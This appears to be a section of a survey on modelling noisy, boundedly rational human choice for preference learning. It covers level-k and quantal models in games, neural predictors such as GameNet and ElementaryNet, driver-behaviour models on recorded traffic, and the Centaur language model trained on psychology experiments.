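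### Five models and one small game

Here is an invented game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 30, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 20, 12 | 16, 18 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The column player earns more from Right whatever the row player does, and the row player's best reply to Right is Bottom. The only equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, and it predicts that nobody will choose Top.

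Level-k models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the standard version, a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent. We can add noise with the Boltzmann rule, using a β of 0.25:

- A level-1 row player expects Left and Right to be equally likely, so Top is worth 20 on average and Bottom 18. The probability of Top is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25 × 2)), or 62%.
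- A level-1 column player reasons in the same way. Right is worth 19 on average and Left 11, so the probability of Right is 88%.
- A level-2 row player expects that 88%. Top is now worth 0.12 × 30 + 0.88 × 10, or 12.4, and Bottom is worth 16.5. The probability of Top falls to 26%.

The two row players value money identically and are equally noisy, but they lean towards opposite actions.

In a cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If level-0 and level-1 players are equally common, a level-2 row player expects the column player to choose Right 69% of the time and chooses Top 43% of the time. In the original model, players above level 0 respond without error. Quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH) adds Boltzmann noise to their responses.

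In quantal response equilibrium, both players choose noisily and each correctly anticipates the other's choice probabilities, so the model needs no levels of reasoning. For this game, it predicts that the row player chooses Top 28% of the time and the column player chooses Right 86% of the time.

A learner that assumes the wrong model here can seriously misjudge a person's values. If it assumes that everyone expects Right, a person who chooses Top seems to be giving up 6 points so that the opponent can have 2 more. The learner may infer generosity when the person wanted the higher average payoff and didn't think about the opponent's incentives.

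### Noise and limited reasoning together

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models on ten earlier experiments with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They scored each model by the likelihood it gave to choices in held-out games.

In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. To give Nash equilibrium a usable score, Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that some players choose at random. In the best fit, this random play made up well over half of the prediction.

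Models with Boltzmann noise but no levels beat the simplest level-based models on five datasets and lost to them on five others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k, which combines noise and levels, did best overall. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tested 29 variants and recommended a QCH model with two parameters, the average level and β, compared with five in the original quantal level-k. The simpler model made the held-out choices about 65 times more probable, which is a small improvement when spread over thousands of choices.

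The estimated levels of reasoning were low. Colin Camerer and colleagues had suggested an average of 1.5 steps for their cognitive hierarchy model, while Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated 0.70 to 0.76. Quantal level-k classified 32% of players as level-0, even though it allowed for noise separately.

### GameNet

If so many people are level-0 players, a model needs a good description of what they do. Errors in that description also affect predictions for higher-level players, because the model assumes they respond to lower-level play. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown improved predictions by replacing random level-0 play with a combination of simple rules. For example, a player might look for the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest outcome or the largest total for both players. A level-0 player can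 therefore think about the payoffs, but doesn't form a belief about the opponent and respond to it.

In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) instead used a neural network to learn the level-0 behaviour. Later papers call their system GameNet. An ordinary network takes a payoff table as a fixed list of numbers, so it has to learn that swapping two rows doesn't change the game. The ordinary networks they tried often overfitted and could handle only one size of table.

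GameNet avoids both problems by applying the same weights to every cell. Each unit produces a new table by taking a weighted sum of the corresponding cells in the previous layer and then applying a simple nonlinear function. Swapping two rows of the game therefore swaps the same two rows in the output. "Pooling" units also give each cell the maximum of its row and the maximum of its column, so the network can compare cells. After the last layer, the network adds up each row and turns the sums into choice probabilities.

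These "feature layers" supply the level-0 prediction. Action response layers then carry out the level-k reasoning by calculating the expected value of each action against the opponent's predicted behaviour and applying the Boltzmann rule. The final prediction is a weighted average over levels.

On data from nine experiments, GameNet predicted play better than QCH with hand-built level-0 rules. The gain was considerably larger than the gain QCH had shown when those rules replaced random level-0 play. GameNet performed best with no strategic levels. Adding them improved the fit to the training data but made predictions on held-out games worse.

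That result could mean that people don't reason about their opponents the way level-k models describe, or that the feature layers had learned to do the strategic reasoning themselves.

### ElementaryNet

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that GameNet's feature layers can reason strategically. Their proof gives explicit weights for a network with three hidden layers. In the invented game above, it would work like this:

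1. Pooling finds the column player's highest payoff from each action, which is 12 for Left and 20 for Right.
2. Pooling again finds the higher of the two, 20.
3. The network compares the results of the first two steps and marks the Right column with ones and the Left column with zeros.
4. It uses the marks to keep the row player's payoffs under Right (10 and 16) and sets the others to zero.
5. It converts these into probabilities, which favour Bottom.

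This is a Boltzmann response to an opponent who aims for the highest payoff in the table. The supposedly non-strategic part of GameNet can therefore predict the opponent's move from the opponent's payoffs and respond to it. The proof doesn't show that the trained 2016 network did this, but it removes the main reason for reading the 2016 result as evidence against strategic reasoning.

ElementaryNet blocks this route. Before the flexible layers see the game, it merges the two payoffs in each cell into a single number, called a potential:

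potential = a × (own payoff) + b × (opponent's payoff)

If a and b are both 1, the cells (10, 20) and (28, 2) both become 30, and later layers can't distinguish them. Strategic reasoning uses the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent and the player's own payoffs to respond, so it must keep the two separate. The network can combine several potentials, but it turns each one into its own prediction and only averages the results. d'Eon and colleagues proved that no such average can equal a Boltzmann response to a sensible prediction of the opponent, meaning one that at least favours an action that is far better whatever happens. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, a network of this kind either ignores the opponent's payoffs or keeps assigning appreciable probability to some actions however bad they become.

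The tests used 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve experiments. d'Eon and colleagues trained on 60% of the games, tuned on 20% and tested on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They scored predictions by squared error, which d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) recommend in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* because it satisfies the conditions they propose for such scores.

ElementaryNet and GameNet predicted equally well when QCH supplied the higher levels, and both did far better than QCH with random level-0 players. Without the higher levels, ElementaryNet did worse than even that baseline. So a model whose level-0 part can't imitate strategic reasoning needs explicit strategic reasoning to predict what people do, although the 2016 results had seemed to show that this was unnecessary.

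More than 70% of players are still classified as level 0 in the fitted model, compared with 33% when level-0 players are assumed to choose at random. Much of what the simpler model treats as noisy strategic play may therefore come from level-0 players following richer rules. The exact structure of the higher levels made little difference.

The opponent's payoffs matter even at level 0. When the potential included only the player's own payoffs, predictions were much worse and close to the baseline. A version with four fixed potentials (own payoff, opponent's payoff, sum and difference) did better, but not as well as a single learned potential. In the 2025 version, fixed potentials like these did not worsen predictions, so the learned potential's advantage seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

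A preference learner has to decide how to interpret a weight on the opponent's payoff. Someone who aims for the largest total payoff may care about the opponent, or may use the total as a shortcut for finding an outcome that both players will aim for. ElementaryNet treats the weight as part of level-0 behaviour, but a learner could equally treat it as part of the person's values, and good predictions don't show which is right.

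### More than 90,000 choices in generated games

Because d'Eon and colleagues had only 366 games, their models' scores depended heavily on how the games were split between training and testing. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated a much larger set of games at random, much as the organisers of the gamble competitions had done. They produced 1,208 tables with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Counting each table once from each player's side gives 2,416 games. They kept only games that have a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and they limited the share of games in which a player has a dominant action, because random generation produces so many such games.

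The 4,673 participants were Americans recruited online through Prolific. Each played 20 games against changing opponents without feedback, and one randomly chosen game determined a bonus of up to 50 cents. Participants made 93,460 choices in total, or about 39 per game.

The basic model combines level-k reasoning, Boltzmann noise and risk aversion. The player applies the Boltzmann rule, with noise parameter β_self, to each action's expected utility given what they expect the opponent to do. The utility of x points is (1 − e^(−αx))/α, so a positive α means risk aversion. Another parameter, β_other, sets how consistently the player expects the opponent to choose. In some versions β_other equals β_self, and in others it is estimated separately ("belief noise").

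Each of these models keeps its parameters the same for every game. Zhu and colleagues then let neural networks set some of the parameters from the payoff table, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The network can therefore make a player noisier in one game than in another, but it can't predict choices directly. For comparison, they also trained an unconstrained network that predicts choice rates directly from the table.

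The table gives their completeness scores, with the unconstrained network as the ceiling. The MSEs are from the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues.

| Model | Set separately for each game | MSE | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict one half | – | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | – | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Level-1, noise, risk aversion | Nothing | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level-2, noise, belief noise, risk aversion | Nothing | 0.0182 | 86% |
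| Level-1, noise, risk aversion | β_self | 0.0145 | 91% |
| Level-2, noise, belief noise, risk aversion | β_self and β_other | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, noise, belief noise, risk aversion | Both, and the share of each level | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 0.0073 | 100% |

The 22% score for Nash equilibrium is generous. The other scores average MSE and R², but according to the preprint, this one uses only R². Measured by MSE, its completeness is about −94%, which is much worse than predicting one half every time. Nash equilibrium often correctly predicts which action is more popular, but it predicts near-unanimity where people are divided.

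Even the unconstrained network has some error beyond sampling noise. With about 39 people per game, sampling noise alone should produce an MSE of about 0.0043. With this noise removed, the level-1 model with fixed parameters misses the true choice rate by about 13 percentage points, the best readable model by about 7, and the unconstrained network by about 5 or 6.

Letting β_self vary between games matters more than the depth of reasoning. It raises the level-1 model from 82% to 91%, a larger gain than moving to level 2 with separate belief noise. In the preprint, a level-2 model reaches 86% with fixed parameters, 94% if only β_self varies, and 74% if only β_other does. The network could have matched the fixed-parameter model by learning to output a constant, so the drop to 74% must come from overfitting or poor training. Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions scores 86% with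 fixed parameters and 95% with both kinds of noise varying, almost the same as the level-2 model, so these data provide little evidence about whether people reason in levels.

On average, the fitted β_self is 9.28 and β_other is 1.09, so people in the model expect much noisier play from opponents than they produce themselves. Wright and Leyton-Brown had found a similar gap in their data and pointed out that a level-2 player who expects a mix of level-0 and level-1 opponents would look much the same, so people may not really be underestimating others.

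### What makes a game hard

To find out why β_self varies, Zhu and colleagues calculated 18 features of each game and used a LASSO regression, which drops features that add little, to predict the noise in each game. The regression kept seven. The resulting complexity index rises when:

- no equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff
- the player's highest possible payoff is large compared with the opponent's
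- the player's own payoffs vary widely
- it takes more rounds of "if I do this, they will do that" before the best replies settle down
- the player's highest possible payoff is large
- the two actions involve more difficult trade-offs

The seventh feature, a measure of asymmetry between the players' payoffs, has a small weight in the opposite direction.

The measure of trade-offs, called excess dissimilarity, is easy to work out. If one action pays a or b, depending on the opponent, and the other pays c or d, it is

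|a − c|/2 + |b − d|/2 − |(a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2|

The excess dissimilarity for the row player in the invented game is 5 + 3 − 2, or 6. If Top's payoffs were 22 and 18 instead of 30 and 10, its average lead over Bottom would still be 2, but the excess dissimilarity would be 0, because Top would be better whatever the opponent did. A level-1 model with a single β predicts 62% for Top in both versions, though most people would presumably find the second much easier.

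The index was built from choices, so Zhu and colleagues also checked it against other signs of difficulty. In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.21). In a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games, 1,008 new participants also rated how certain they were that they had made their best choice. The index correlated at 0.23 with response time and at 0.24 with uncertainty. As in the main experiment, choice rates responded less to differences in expected utility when the index was high.

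The correlations are in the right direction but weak, each accounting for only about 5% of the variation between games. The index explains a third of the variation in the fitted noise, and two of its features, the player's highest payoff and the asymmetry, have the opposite sign from what the researchers predicted. The evidence that noise depends on the game is stronger than the evidence for this formula. When Zhu and colleagues tested models from the main experiment on the follow-up games, the version with all three varying parameters had an MSE of 0.0081, against 0.0203 for the fixed level-1 model.

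These results help answer a question the gamble data left open, whether the rest of the problem changes what people value or only how consistently they choose. All of these game models keep the utility function fixed across games and still come close to the unconstrained network, so changes in noise can explain most of the effect of context in these games. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't test a rival model with fixed noise and changing utilities.

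### Hard games and weak preferences

The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and the difference in value, so a learner that keeps β fixed attributes every change in consistency to a change in how much the person cares.

Suppose one action is worth 4 points more to someone than the other in each of two games. In the easy game the person's β is 0.5, so they choose the better action 88% of the time. In the hard game their β is 0.1, and they choose it 60% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 0.25 in both would estimate the difference at 8 points in the easy game and 1.6 in the hard one, as if the person cared five times as much about what is at stake in the easy game. More data of the same kind would reduce the learner's uncertainty without correcting these estimates.

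The obvious remedy is to let β depend on the game, but the learner would then have to recalculate β under each hypothesis about the person's values. Zhu and colleagues calculated their index from known amounts of money, whereas a learner doesn't yet know what each outcome is worth to the person. In the invented game, excess dissimilarity is 6 for a row player who cares only about their own payoff, but 4 for one who cares about the total. Response times could give some independent information about difficulty, although people may also be slow because they hardly prefer one action to the other.

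As with gambles, choices in a population can look inconsistent because people differ from one another. If equal numbers of level-0, level-1 and level-2 players in a cognitive hierarchy played the invented game, all with a β of 0.25, about 52% of row players would choose Top. A model that treats everyone as level-1 would need a β of about 0.04 to match that rate. Zhu and colleagues' best model allows for different levels, but this added only one percentage point of completeness, so differences in depth are probably not the main reason the noise varies. However, they studied differences between games, not between people, and each person played each game only once, so the data can't show how much of the apparent noise comes from inconsistency within individuals.

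## Comparing models of drivers on recorded traffic

In a laboratory game, the experimenter states the payoffs and the possible actions, and each person makes one clear choice. On a real road, a driver who waits for a larger gap before turning left trades time for safety, but the analyst doesn't know how many seconds the driver would give up to avoid a given risk. The analyst has to estimate this from the same behaviour used to test the choice rule.

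Drivers steer and accelerate continuously, so the analyst has to decide what counts as one choice. They also respond to each other, so a driver who slows down may be polite or may expect the other car not to stop.

### From recorded paths to choices

Most comparisons start with overhead video, which software converts into the position and speed of every vehicle several times a second. The analyst then works through five steps:

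1. Extract decision points, for example one per second while a car waits to turn. A car that waits ten seconds then contributes ten decisions that are almost identical.
2. Define manoeuvres by sorting continuous movements into options such as "turn" and "wait". A driver who creeps forward to claim a gap fits neither option well.
3. Specify utilities, usually as a weighted sum of progress, safety and comfort. The analyst either sets the weights by hand or estimates them.
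4. Fit the choice rule, including the amount of noise.
5. Test the model on decisions that were not used to fit it.

The choices made at each step can change which model predicts best. Suppose that turning now gives a driver 0.3 more progress than waiting, but 0.4 less safety. If both have a weight of 0.25, waiting is better by 0.025, so turning is an error. If progress has a weight of 0.30 and safety 0.20, turning is better by 0.01, so turning is correct. For a driver who turns, a model with little noise would score poorly under the first set of weights and well under the second.

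### Twenty-five models at one intersection

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models of drivers using drone footage of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The footage covers 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points.

For every car turning left or right, Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game each second between that car and the cars whose paths could cross its own. Each driver first picks a manoeuvre and then a path for the next five seconds. The utility of a path depends on progress, the gap to other cars, and whether the driver respects pedestrians' right of way. They set the weights by hand, at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

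The models belong to three families, which differ in how drivers pick a manoeuvre:

- In the level-0 models, every driver favours the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome or the one with the best worst case, with some noise.
- In the quantal level-k models, some drivers are level-0 and the rest respond noisily to level-0 drivers. The fitted models put about half of the drivers in each group.
- In Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, drivers usually choose an equilibrium manoeuvre, but sometimes choose another by mistake. The probability of a mistake is proportional to exp(−λ × utility lost), where λ plays the role of β in the Boltzmann model.

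The models also differ in which paths they assume drivers imagine for the other cars. Drivers may consider only one typical path, that path plus the most extreme ones the lane and manoeuvre allow, or that path plus random variations on it.

Nash equilibrium with errors fitted the data best when drivers were assumed to consider the extreme paths. It also beat both other families of models on held-out data, averaged over 30 random splits, when drivers were assumed to consider more than one path. When they were assumed to consider only the typical path, it predicted worse than all the other models.

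Nash equilibrium did much worse in one-shot laboratory games. It may do better in traffic because drivers have years of practice and share rules about who goes first. The comparison was also limited because it modeled no drivers above level 1 and didn't test quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers would take each other's errors into account.

λ depended more on the driving situation than on the choice of model. Across all 25 models, the average λ was between 12.5 and 27.7 when drivers were preparing to turn left, and between 174 and 861 when they were carrying out a right turn. For one of the best-fitting models, the figures were 27.7 and 386. If a manoeuvre's utility is 0.05 lower than that of the equilibrium manoeuvre, a driver with a λ of 27.7 is a quarter as likely to choose it as the equilibrium one, while a driver with a λ of 386 would almost never choose it. No model was best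 in every situation, and a level-0 model had the highest λ for drivers who accelerated or braked hard.

A high λ doesn't necessarily mean that drivers chose carefully. Sarkar and Czarnecki estimated λ from the average utility that drivers lost. If two manoeuvres differ in utility by only 0.01, a driver who tosses a coin loses 0.005 on average, which corresponds to a λ of 200. Some of the variation in λ between situations may therefore reflect how similar the options were. The held-out scores are better evidence, because they use the probability that each model gave to the manoeuvre the driver chose.

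The hand-set weights create another problem for a preference learner. Sarkar and Czarnecki point out that a manoeuvre counts as an error only relative to the assumed utilities. In their example, a driver whose livelihood depends on the car may value safety differently from someone who owns several cars. Their models would treat that difference as noise. They suggest learning the weights from data in future work.

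### Prospect theory at a roundabout

In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) did learn the weights. They studied 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout, with one car in each pair about to enter and the other already inside. The task was to predict whether the entering car would go first or wait.

They estimated the model in stages, so that a driver's goals would not get mixed up with the driver's attitude to risk:

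1. They took recordings in which the driver did not face this decision and fitted a Boltzmann model to whole paths. This gave weights for keeping up with traffic, accelerating gently, avoiding jerky movements and staying clear of the other car.
2. They used these weights to calculate the utility of three outcomes: entering while the other car yields, entering and having to brake because it doesn't, and waiting.
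3. They fitted the two parameters of cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to the drivers' decisions.

The fitted value function was almost straight, with an exponent of 0.98. The probability weighting parameter γ was 0.67, close to the median of 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman found for gains. Sun and colleagues conclude that drivers distort probabilities much as people do in other settings.

This conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody observed. Sun and colleagues assumed that the chance of the other car yielding was

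P(other car yields) = 1 / [1 + exp(T_entering − T_other)]

where each T is the time in seconds that a car needs to reach the crossing point. If the entering car would get there 2.2 seconds earlier, the formula gives 90%. With a γ of 0.67, the driver acts as if the chance were 76%. The driver may be underweighting a true 90% chance, or may correctly believe that only 76% of drivers would yield. (The paper's printed formula for the value of entering also attaches the decision weights to the wrong outcomes. If this is more than a misprint, the fitted γ has a different meaning.) The comparison also left out expected utility with the same learned weights, so it can't show that probability weighting improved the predictions.

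CPT predicted 95.45% of the test cases correctly. A rule based only on the two arrival times predicted 81.82%. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may come down to three cases.

A neural network scored 97%, but on an easier test than CPT's. Sun and colleagues cut the 67 encounters into 2,680 one-second frames, about 40 per encounter, and shuffled the frames before splitting them, so the network's training data included other frames from the encounters it was tested on. When they held out whole encounters instead, its accuracy fell to 65%. Sun and colleagues use the 97% figure when they present CPT as performing about as well as the network with much less data.

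On that fairer test, CPT did much better than the network, as we would expect from the results on gambles when there are only about 54 encounters to train on.

### Learning values and noise together

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates utility weights and noise at the same time, using 819 frames of drone data on left-turning and oncoming cars at two intersections in Florida. The left-turning driver can accelerate, brake or keep a constant speed, and the oncoming driver has five such options.

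The model is a quantal response equilibrium. Utility is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and a fixed bonus that reflects right of way. Because only the product of λ and utility affects the predictions, Lian and colleagues fix the scale by making the three weights sum to one.

A small neural network adjusts the weights and λ to make the recorded actions more probable, and the model then recalculates both drivers' choice probabilities. Fitting repeats these two steps until the probabilities settle, which took 15 rounds.

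The network learns a separate λ for each distance from the point where the paths cross. Oncoming drivers became more consistent as they approached that point. Left-turning drivers were most consistent about 12 metres away. This agrees with the evidence from laboratory games and the Waterloo intersection that one fixed level of noise is too simple.

The learned weights are harder to interpret as values. Safety had an average weight of 0.51 for left-turning drivers and 0.36 for oncoming drivers. But the same person may turn left on one trip and drive straight on the next, so the difference probably comes from the driver's role. The weights also change with the actions the two drivers take. Since the right-of-way bonus is a constant, changing its weight can make any pair of actions more or less attractive without explaining why drivers prefer that pair.

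The model predicted 78.8% of left-turning drivers' actions and 78.5% of oncoming drivers' actions. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Lian and colleagues used accuracy on the test data to decide when to stop training.

The only comparison between the new model and Nash equilibrium was in simulation. Across 1,000 simulated encounters, cars took an average of 9.11 seconds to get through with the new model and 10.20 seconds with Nash equilibrium. There were 19 collisions with the new model, 23 with Nash equilibrium, and 15 when the new model kept its initial, unfitted parameters. These results measure how smoothly simulated traffic flows, so they don't show which model better predicts what people do.

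### When a driver acts

The models so far predict which manoeuvre a driver chooses at a given moment. Evidence-accumulation models also predict when the driver acts. In the common drift-diffusion version, the driver's accumulated evidence D changes according to

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, which might depend on how quickly another car is approaching, and σ dW is random noise. The driver acts when D reaches a boundary, and a more cautious driver has a higher boundary.

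The same delay can therefore have different causes. A driver who gathers evidence at 0.5 units per second and has a decision boundary of 1 takes two seconds on average. A more cautious driver, with a boundary of 2, takes equally long if they gather evidence twice as fast. If both have the same noise, the first driver's delays will vary more, so the two could be distinguished from many decisions but not from one. A preference learner that ignored this process might mistake slow perception for a preference for waiting, or late braking for a taste for risk.

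*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to drivers, pedestrians and other road users. Several comparisons found that accumulated evidence explains the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what the person sees at that moment. But accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of models.

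Most of the 28 publications did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them, and most of those that estimated parameters pooled data across participants. So the evidence that these models would predict behavior in a new situation, or the behavior of a particular person, is much weaker than the number of publications might suggest.

### Simulators trained on recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated drivers for testing and training. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) explains that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA usually move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. Rules can reproduce overall traffic patterns but don't capture well how much individual drivers vary. A replayed car can't respond when the car being tested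 does something new.

Newer simulators, such as TrafficBots, Symphony and BITS, learn from recordings. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a shared benchmark for such systems. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to output the action a person took in each recorded situation. Other methods predict the movements of all the cars together, or use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

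A cloned driver may predict each recorded action well and still drive badly. In a simulation, each situation follows from the model's own earlier actions instead of a person's, as in a recording, so small errors can build up until the car reaches a situation that no recording covers.

### How well the Waymo recordings represent real driving

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a popular source of training data, consists of 103,354 20-second clips recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars, mostly before 2021. Software then smoothed each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames. Smoothing removes tracking errors, but it can also remove abrupt braking and delays in starting.

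Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in the Phoenix area in 2023. They looked at three situations:

- When a queue started moving at a green light, driverless taxis in Phoenix followed the human-driven car in front after about 2 seconds. This was shorter than any such interval in the Waymo data. The comparison used 7 cases from Phoenix and 169 from Waymo.
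- When cars braked to a stop behind another car, 5 of the 38 Phoenix episodes were very unlikely under a model built from 775 Waymo episodes.
- The 13 lane changes in Phoenix differed more from 200 Waymo lane changes than those differed from one another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset underrepresents short gaps and sharp braking, and that models fitted to it may understate how variable and risky real driving is. The differences remained after they corrected for measurement error in the Phoenix data. But their significance tests for braking and lane changes overstate the strength of the evidence. The braking test, for example, treats 29,450 pairwise distances as independent, although they come from only 38 Phoenix episodes.

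Most of this evidence is about driverless taxis, whose software has changed since 2021. The cities and recording methods also differed, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause.

The evidence about human drivers is mixed. When people followed other people at a green light, the Phoenix and Waymo intervals did not differ significantly (p = 0.125). But the Waymo intervals were longer than those Lin and Thomas reported in 2005 for three American intersections, averaging 2.89 seconds compared with 2.31 for the second car in the queue, and 2.21 compared with 1.86 for the sixth.

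If smoothing caused some of this difference, a preference learner trained on the Waymo data would overestimate the gaps people want. Unlike random noise in people's choices, this error would not average out with more clips.

### Realistic drivers and useful drivers

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a realistic driver model is also the best partner for training a self-driving car. It compares eight driver models. Three are rule-based and three are neural networks, all six fitted to recordings of German motorways, and the other two accelerate at random.

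One of their measures of realism compares simulated and human traffic on speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front, and relative speed. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Driver model | Average difference from human traffic | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.03 | 63% |
| Random acceleration | 0.05 | 91% |
| Random acceleration, more sideways movement | 0.06 | 98% |
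| Network that predicts a range of actions | 0.10 | 49% |
| Network with attention to nearby cars | 0.15 | 45% |
| Gipps rule | 0.23 | 0% |
| Krauß rule | 0.29 | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.31 | 0.06% |

By this measure, cars that accelerate at random are more humanlike than cars that follow any of the three rules, even though the random cars nearly always crash. The measure compares each feature separately, so a model can have the right overall mix of speeds and distances while driving fast at the wrong moments.

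Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a self-driving policy with each of the eight driver models. They tested every policy against all eight models, refitted on separate recordings. They did the same for a robot that takes an object from a person's hand, using six models of the person.

They judged each measure of realism by using it to pick a driver model and calculating the "regret" of that pick. A regret of 0 means the chosen model trained the best policy, and 1 means it trained the worst. For motorway driving, the average difference shown in the table picked the simple network that crashes 63% of the time, and had a regret of 0.00. In the handover task, the same kind of measure had a regret of 1.00.

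Another common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares whole distributions of paths after compressing them into a few numbers. Its regret ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 on the motorway, depending on how the researchers compressed the paths, and was 1.00 every time in the handover task. No measure was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

The overall motorway scores favour policies that can cope with bad drivers, because five of the eight test models crash often. But the policy trained with the Intelligent Driver Model, which drives sensibly, was not the best even when tested against that same model. It earned an average reward of 26.9, less than policies trained with five other models, including all three crash-prone networks.

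Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult partners makes a policy more robust, as long as the partners' behaviour still has some structure. Policies trained with the random drivers did poorly. All the tests used simulated people, so they don't show which policy would be safest among real drivers.

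## Language models trained on pooled psychology experiments

Each of the models described so far covers one kind of behaviour. BEAST, for example, predicts choices between gambles but can't predict how someone will play a game. A language model can take a written description of almost any task as input, so a single model could in principle learn from many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues built such a model, Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

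### From experiments to transcripts

Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments on topics such as risky choice, memory, learning and planning. They rewrote each participant's session as a transcript, with the instructions first and then every stimulus, response and piece of feedback in order. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 responses from 60,092 people. One sample transcript presents the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4 as two lotteries, N and U, with the payoffs and probabilities of each. The participant pressed U, the key for the sure 3.

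Binz and colleagues then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and ordinary training adjusts it to predict all of the text. The researchers counted only errors in predicting participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions.

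They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, and α sets the size of the correction. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so there are 0.15% as many new parameters as original ones. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The result is an estimate of

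P(next response | instructions, everything shown so far, the person's earlier responses)

### Results on new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of 14 task-specific models. That is equivalent to giving each response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the task-specific models. Centaur beat the task-specific model in every experiment that had one, except a grammar-judgment task.

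Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, give separate figures for risky choice:

| Data | Task-specific model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | 0.656 (prospect theory) | 0.534 | 0.427 |
| CPC18 | 0.661 (prospect theory) | 0.412 | 0.339 |
| Decisions from description | 0.612 (prospect theory) | 0.757 | 0.534 |
| Decisions from experience | 0.540 (a learning model) | 0.434 | 0.369 |

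Prospect theory does surprisingly badly on choices13k and CPC18. Its log loss of 0.656 is barely better than the 0.693 from giving each of two options a 50% chance. Yet Peterson and colleagues' neural version of prospect theory predicted 82% of majority choices in choices13k.

The version used here is much cruder. It replaces the usual weighting curve with a straight line, w(p) = a + bp, so each additional outcome raises a gamble's total weight by *a*. It also uses one set of parameters for everyone and ignores people's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues didn't test BEAST or its hybrids, so their results don't show that Centaur beats the best specialised models of risky choice.

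### The effect of earlier responses

Even a perfect model of average choice rates probably couldn't match Centaur's log loss of 0.43 on choices13k. If 70% of people choose an option, a model that predicts 70% has a log loss of 0.61. A log loss of 0.43 would require the typical problem to split people about 85 to 15. But even when one gamble in choices13k is plainly better than the other, it typically gets only about 80% of the choices.

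Centaur can do better because its input includes what the person just chose. Without feedback, the CPC15 students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time. A rule that ignores the gambles and always gives a repeat a probability of 87% would have a log loss of about 0.39 on those choices.

Binz and colleagues checked this themselves on choices13k and on an experiment about smaller, sooner rewards versus larger, later ones. With the full transcript, Centaur beat their estimate of the best achievable score, which assumed that people's responses don't depend on their earlier ones. When they gave Centaur each problem on its own, it only matched the task-specific models, at about half of the estimated ceiling. (Centaur had learned from full transcripts, so isolated problems may have put it at a disadvantage.)

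Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the two sources of information separately across more tasks. Centaur still beat task-specific models when they gave it only the earlier responses, but it underperformed in some experiments when they gave it only the task.

This criticism applies to prediction as well as explanation. Centaur may predict a person's twentieth choice very well but predict their first choice in a new situation no better than a simple theory does.

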